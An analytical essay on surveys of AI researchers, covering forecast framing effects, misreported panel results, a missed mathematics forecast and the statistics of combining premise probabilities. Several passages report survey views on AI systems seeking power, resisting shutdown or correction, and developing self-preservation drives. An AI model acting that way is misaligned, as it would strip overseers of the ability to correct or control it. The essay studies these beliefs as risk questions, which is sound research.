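Occupations consist of tasks, yet in all three waves, respondents who forecast when all occupations would be automated gave a date more than 60 years later than respondents who forecast when all tasks would be. The gap in 2023 was about 70 years.

The gap is just as clear in the median answers before any averaging, which Adamczewski (2024) calculated from the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* It therefore does not seem to come from the way AI Impacts averages its forecasts. The averaging could have produced a gap because some respondents answered "never", which the organisers entered as 100 million years. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event reached a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within a certain number of years.

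| Median answer | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The questions about tasks and occupations differ in more than one word. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automated, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem much further away. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

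Grace and colleagues suggest two more explanations, based on their test interviews. Some people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may forecast when employers will adopt the machines, although both questions are explicitly about feasibility. None of these explanations has enough evidence to settle the matter.

Adamczewski found that the result for tasks, which gives the earlier date, had received far more coverage than the result for occupations, and suggests combining the two. Doing so, and using medians instead of averages, gives a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

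### Years, probabilities and example odds

The table also shows a framing effect unrelated to the meaning of "task". Respondents who named years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities reached 50 percent only at 40 years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues found a similar gap, 17 years against 34. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The well-known date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057, and few respondents may have had 2047 itself in mind.

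Naming a cause may have affected answers to the extinction questions. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and another gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the second event and 5 percent for the first. People often answer in round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could have moved the median from 5 to 10. Naming a specific cause can also make an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

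The largest framing effect on record comes from another survey, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI. Some first read the odds of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

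On that scale, an answer of 5 percent would become 1 in 20 million. Grace doubts that her respondents meant anything so small. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5, and many respondents gave 10 percent or more. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. She adds that researchers who have thought more about AI's impacts have presumably seen more examples of unlikely events, yet they give slightly higher probabilities.

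This effect matters less for most premise questions because they offer only a few broad answers. A researcher who gives power-seeking a 5 percent chance and one who gives it a 1 in 20 million chance both choose "very unlikely". Examples of rare events would change the results only if they moved people's estimates from one band to another, for instance from 30 percent to below 10 percent.

Other changes in wording can still affect results when the answer bands are broad, and AI Impacts has rarely tested the premise questions for this. Three different questions cover explosive progress, but each question about Russell's argument, the eleven traits and the eleven scenarios has had only one wording. The results are more reliable for comparing years that used the same wording than for judging whether a majority of researchers accepts a premise.

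### A forecast about a panel, reported as a forecast about AI

A write-up of survey results can fail to preserve a question's carefully chosen wording. This happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

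The panellists had instead estimated what *percentage of the panel* would pick the rapid scenario in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, spotted the problem, and the blogger titotal explained it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A footnote in the report had described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

These differences matter because two experts with very different views of AI can give the same estimate of the panel's votes. Suppose the first puts the chance of rapid progress at 23 percent and trusts the whole panel to recognise it. The second puts the chance at only 5 percent, but thinks that 80 percent of the panel would say "rapid" if it happened, and that 20 percent would say so even if it didn't:

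- First expert: 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%
- Second expert: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

Some panellists probably answered the simpler question by mistake, so it is unclear what the 23 percent measures. The scenarios filled more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The Institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It said that in 2030 it could count the panel's votes and score each forecast, whereas people might still disagree about how rapid progress had been. It also said that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points, and proposed asking panellists directly how likely rapid progress is and adding a separate question that the Institute could score.

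Bouchard had another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panellists who thought this too optimistic had no slower scenario to choose, and reading the scenario may have raised their expectations.

The ESPAI's own write-up contains a similar slip. A chart caption presents respondents' verdict on the argument for explosive progress as a prediction that such progress will happen. In both cases the published sentence is simpler and more interesting than the question respondents answered, so people are more likely to quote it.

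### What the respondents got wrong about mathematics

The 2023 survey also included forecasts for 39 specific tasks, and events have already tested some of them. One task was to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2050, 27 years after the survey. Another was to come up with theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and prove them, routinely and without help. They expected that to take 22 years.

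In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Two months later *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The forecast for unsolved problems was therefore more than 20 years too late. The other task is stricter, because a system has to produce such theorems routinely, but 2045 now looks far too late for that as well.

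A 50 percent date is not a claim that nothing will happen sooner. If the yearly chance stayed the same, a 50 percent chance within 27 years would mean about a 7 percent chance within three:

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 0.07

This one result counts against the respondents, but it doesn't prove they were bad forecasters, because an event with a 7 percent chance does sometimes happen. They were wrong about the order of events as well as the pace. They expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem a decade after that, but AI solved such a problem first.

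A forecast of this kind is also much easier to prove wrong if AI arrives before the forecast date than if it arrives after. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A reader of AI Impacts' announcement pointed out that a task nobody has done may still have been feasible. The record will therefore contain clear cases of AI arriving earlier than forecast, but few clear cases of it arriving later.

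Researchers seem to think that some earlier forecasts were too early. Respondents in the later waves gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey. It would be a mistake to correct for the error about mathematics by moving every forecast two decades closer.

### Which premise answers depend on timing

The error matters most for the eleven traits, because respondents were judging AI systems in 2043. The survey's forecasts imply about a 42 percent chance of HLMI by then. A researcher who accepts that figure, and is 90 percent sure that systems will seek power once they reach HLMI but not before, should call the trait "unlikely" (38 percent). If the chance of HLMI by 2043 were 80 percent, the same researcher should call it "likely" (72 percent). Respondents who underestimated the pace of AI may therefore have given answers that were too low, given their own views of how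 such systems will behave.

The value of working on Russell's problem today also depends on how soon powerful AI is expected. A researcher who rated this work low in 2023 because powerful AI seemed 50 years away would have reason to rate it higher after the proofs of 2026. Anyone who had little concern about a goals catastrophe because they didn't expect sufficiently powerful systems within the survey's thirty years would also have reason to be more concerned.

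The direction of the error is less clear for the question about explanations in 2028, because faster progress could make systems harder to understand or produce better tools for understanding them.

The forecasts of a technological speed-up assume that HLMI exists, so they do not depend on when it arrives. Still, respondents who underestimated how soon AI could do mathematics may also have underestimated how much it could contribute to other research, and so how quickly progress would accelerate after HLMI. But the main objections to explosive progress are that computing power is limited, experiments are slow and discoveries get harder to make, and an AI proving a theorem does not change any of these.

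The question of whether Russell's argument points at an important problem depends least on timing. An optimiser that ignores some of the things people care about will sacrifice them under the conditions he describes, whether somebody builds it in 2030 or 2100. A researcher can be wrong by decades about when AI will solve a famous problem and still judge well how hard it is to write down the right objective.

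## Comparing the answers: where agreement falls away

Most researchers in these surveys expect very capable AI and take the alignment problem seriously, yet their typical estimate for a catastrophe is only 5 or 10 percent. They may disagree that AI systems would seek power or that change would be sudden. They may also accept that the problem is real but not think it deserves priority now.

Doubt about power-seeking has the best evidence of the three, but the surveys can't settle where agreement falls, because they used different scales and asked different people many of the questions. A low final probability can also result from moderate doubt at every step, without a sharp drop at any one. A researcher who gives each of five steps a 55 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 5 percent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

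### Extinction and loss of control

In 2023 each ESPAI respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All respondents also estimated the probability that the long-run impact of HLMI would be extremely bad. The table combines figures from both versions of the paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Event | Answers | Median | Average | Gave at least 10% |
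|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median estimate for extinction from loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the first can't be more likely than the second, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

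No single respondent contradicted themselves, because different random groups answered the two questions. When the same thing happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it could be noise. That was reasonable with only 149 and 162 answers, but the 2023 groups were much larger. Their averages differed by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard deviations of 23 and 26 points give a standard error of about 1.2 points for that difference:

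√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2

If both groups had the same view on average, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 surveys. The 2022 averages also differed in the same direction, by 4.8 points. The wording probably had an effect, though noise could also have contributed to the difference between the medians of 10 and 5.

AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated a similar effect in 1983. One group of students estimated the chance of a deadly flood somewhere in North America, and another group gave a higher chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The earthquake provides a story, as does "human inability to control" AI, while respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of a story themselves.

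The answers don't show which estimate is more accurate. Respondents may overestimate the risk of losing control because it is vivid, or they may underestimate the overall risk because they don't think of loss of control unless somebody mentions it.

On the long-run question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in all three waves (2016, 2022 and 2023). In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, it was 2 percent. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2019 survey went to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20 percent in 2016 and 2019, and 10 percent in 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have become less optimistic after 2019, but AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable because that survey reworded many questions and changed the definition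 of HLMI.

The share of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, which is too large a fall to be noise. However, the average answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years moved by about one percentage point or less, so the fall is only weak evidence that researchers had become less worried about extinction.

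### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. It defines safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities.

| Society should prioritise safety research | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
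| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| *Number of answers* | *167* | *263* | *1,329* |

The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose from 49 percent in 2016 to about 69 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Almost all of the increase was in the answer "much more". Opinion may have changed more than the table shows, because respondents compare the priority they want with the current level. If society gave safety research more priority in 2023 than in 2016, someone who chose "more" in 2023 wanted a higher level than someone who chose it in 2016.

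A researcher could want more safety research and still reject every claim about power-seeking and extinction. The question's examples of safety research include policy research and work on making AI systems easier to understand, and supporting these doesn't require accepting those claims.

### The main results along the chain

The table follows the five-step chain. Explosive progress comes before containment because it would leave people less time to correct a mistake. The last rows cover what people should do about the problem.

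| Step | Main result | Scale | Year | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | Probability | 2023 | 1,714 in the ESPAI |
| | 78% accepted that general AI will come | Agreement | 2022 | 94 of Gates's interviewees |
| Its objectives are hard to get right | 54% called Russell's problem very important or higher | Importance | 2023 | 1,322 in the ESPAI |
| | 57% called it harder than other AI problems | Difficulty | 2023 | 1,274 in the ESPAI |
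| | 58% accepted the alignment argument | Agreement | 2022 | 95 of Gates's interviewees |
| It seeks power or resists correction | Median below "even chance" for power-seeking in 2043 | Probability | 2023 | 649–667 in the ESPAI |
| | 60% accepted the shutdown argument | Agreement | 2022 | 91 of Gates's interviewees |
| | 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control | Agreement | 2025 | Up to 111 in Field's survey |
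| Progress becomes explosive | 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct | Probability | 2023 | 299 in the ESPAI |
| | Median of 20% for a dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI, and 80% within 30 | Probability | 2023 | About 298 in the ESPAI |
| People fail to contain it | Median of 10% for extinction or similar through loss of control | Probability | 2023 | 661 in the ESPAI |
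| | 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off | Agreement | 2025 | Up to 111 in Field's survey |
| The result is catastrophic | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome | Probability | 2023 | 2,704 in the ESPAI |
| | 36% found a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible | Agreement | 2022 | Up to 327 NLP researchers |
| | Over 30% had substantial or extreme concern about a goals catastrophe | Concern | 2023 | About 1,345 in the ESPAI |
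| The problem deserves priority | 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems | Value | 2023 | 1,321 in the ESPAI |
| | 70% wanted more priority for safety research | Priority | 2023 | 1,329 in the ESPAI |

Much of the apparently steady fall in the numbers from the top of the table to the catastrophe rows comes from a change of scale. The 54 percent for Russell's problem is a share of respondents, while the 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome is the median respondent's probability. Every respondent could give a catastrophe a 5 percent chance and still think the problem very important.

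Comparisons are more reliable when the same people rated several claims on the same scale. Only a few such comparisons exist, and agreement doesn't fall away at the same claim in all of them.

### Do researchers stop at power-seeking?

The same people apparently rated all eleven traits in the ESPAI question, so a different sample or scale can't explain why power-seeking came last.

In Gates's interviews, agreement fell at an earlier step, by 20 percentage points between general AI and the alignment argument. It did not fall again for the shutdown argument, which is about a system avoiding correction. Half of Field's respondents also agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

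Part of this difference may arise because only the ESPAI question has the 2043 deadline, and because Gates tended to argue with the interviewees.

The answers to the loss-of-control question are also evidence against a sharp drop in agreement at power-seeking. Of the respondents, 51 percent gave extinction through loss of control a probability of at least 10 percent, while anyone who thought the whole idea absurd should have given it a very low one. However, respondents may have imagined people losing control in another way, for instance by handing over so many decisions that nobody could take them back.

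A respondent who called power-seeking unlikely could still put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10 percent, for example by giving power-seeking a 30 percent chance and thinking that one case in three would end that way. So the low rating for power-seeking is evidence of doubt, but it doesn't show that researchers reject the argument at this step.

### Do they doubt the speed?

The same people also made the forecasts of a technological speed-up, using the same scale. The wide gap between their two-year and thirty-year medians supports this account, because it means many researchers who expect dramatic change doubt it will be sudden.

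Doubt about explosive progress may not make researchers less concerned about AI. The share who thought such progress likely was 29 percent in both 2016 and 2023, but over the same period the share who wanted more safety research rose by 21 percentage points, and the share who rated Russell's alignment problem at least very important rose by 15.

These trends show only that beliefs about speed did not drive the increase in concern. Those beliefs could still explain why some researchers remain unconcerned. To test that, somebody would have to check whether respondents who found the explosive progress argument convincing also gave higher probabilities to an extremely bad outcome.

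In the interviews on automated AI research, scepticism about explosive growth and concern about automated research were both common, which suggests that the connection between expecting explosive growth and being concerned may be weak. Explosive growth would strengthen the argument for catastrophe, but a system with the wrong objective could also gain power gradually over decades.

### Do they accept the problem but not the priority?

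Most respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important, but far fewer thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The gap was 62 percentage points in 2016 and still 55 points in 2023.

Much of this gap disappears with a lower threshold for value. If the threshold is "at least as valuable as other problems", the answers come close to those about safety research:

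| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least as valuable to work on now as other problems | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The 2023 results match partly by coincidence, since the questions differ and safety research covers much more than Russell's problem. But both results are evidence against the idea that most researchers see a real problem and want nobody to work on it yet. A respondent may think that alignment deserves as much attention as other problems and currently gets less.

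This explanation may apply better to researchers' own career choices. A respondent gives up nothing by saying that society should do more, but would have to give up a lot to change fields. This could help explain why accepting the alignment argument made so little difference to Gates's interviewees' interest in alignment research.

### Why the premise answers can't be multiplied

Carlsmith could multiply six probabilities because one person estimated them all and each assumed that the earlier premises were true. Survey averages combine many people's answers, and those answers don't assume the earlier premises. Even if a survey asked for conditional probabilities, multiplying the averages could give the wrong answer.

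Suppose half of respondents give each of two premises a 90 percent chance, and the other half give each premise 10 percent. The first half put the chance that both are true at 81 percent, and the second half put it at 1 percent. These average 41 percent. But the average for each premise is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives only 25 percent.

The error can also go the other way. If everyone who accepts one premise rejects the other, the average joint chance is much lower than the product suggests:

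| Half of respondents give | The other half give | Average joint chance | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% | 41% | 25% |
| 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% | 9% | 25% |

The difference between the last two columns is the covariance, which is positive when people who give one premise a high probability tend to do the same for the other:

average of (p × q) = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q

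The error from multiplying average answers grows with the number of premises. If half of respondents gave 90 percent to each of five premises and the other half gave 10 percent, the average chance of all five being true would be about 30 percent. Multiplying the five averages would give about 3 percent.

Adamczewski found opinions this polarised in a reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI, where the probabilities for automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent. The forecasts for automating all *tasks* were less extreme. In Gates's interviews, the share who accepted both the alignment and shutdown arguments was about nine percentage points higher than the product of the shares who accepted each.

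### Which questions the same people answered

Testing the three accounts directly requires answers from the same respondents to more than one question. The 2023 survey collected many of these, but because it assigned questions at random, only some pairs of answers are available.

AI Impacts asked everyone about the long-run impact of HLMI, so those answers can be compared with the answers to any premise question. It gave each person at most one of the three extinction questions and at most one of the three questions about explosive progress. The questions about Russell's argument and the priority of safety research probably went to separate halves of the sample, since their 1,322 and 1,329 answers add up almost exactly to the 2,650 people who finished the survey.

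For most other pairs, the expected overlap follows from the size of each group, assuming that the survey assigned the questions independently:

| Pair of questions | People who probably answered both |
|---|---|
| Importance of Russell's problem; value of working on it now | About 1,300 |
| Importance of Russell's problem; long-run impact of HLMI | About 1,300 |
| Power-seeking; long-run impact of HLMI | About 650 |
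| Importance of Russell's problem; power-seeking | About 320 |
| Explosive progress argument; long-run impact of HLMI | About 300 |
| Power-seeking; extinction through loss of control | About 160 |
| Importance of Russell's problem; explosive progress argument | About 150 |
| Power-seeking; explosive progress argument | About 70 |
| Importance of Russell's problem; priority of safety research | Probably none |

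With 320 people, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about ±0.11, small enough to detect a moderate link between answers on Russell's problem and answers on power-seeking. With 70 people, it is about ±0.23, so only a fairly strong link would be clear. No group large enough to be useful is likely to have answered all the premise questions.

The published analyses don't compare respondents' answers on one premise with their answers on another. The closest result, from Grace and colleagues, compares answers within the long-run question. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Dividing researchers into optimists and pessimists would therefore hide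 that many of them take both possibilities seriously.

Adamczewski's reanalysis deals only with the timing of AI progress. For each respondent, AI Impacts had fitted a type of curve that can't always pass through all three answers. In one case, a respondent gave an event a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match every answer, but the combined forecasts barely changed.

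Replacing averages with medians made more difference, because a minority with extreme views affects an average more than a median. Under the original method, the chance of automating all occupations does not reach 80 percent until 2843. This difference matters for the first step of the argument, but we can't infer from it whether people who expect AI early also expect it to seek power.

In December 2024, AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that anyone could use Adamczewski's code to analyse the survey data. The individual answers are also public, so a simple first test, without another survey, would be to compare how the same 1,300 people rated the importance of Russell's problem and the value of working on it.
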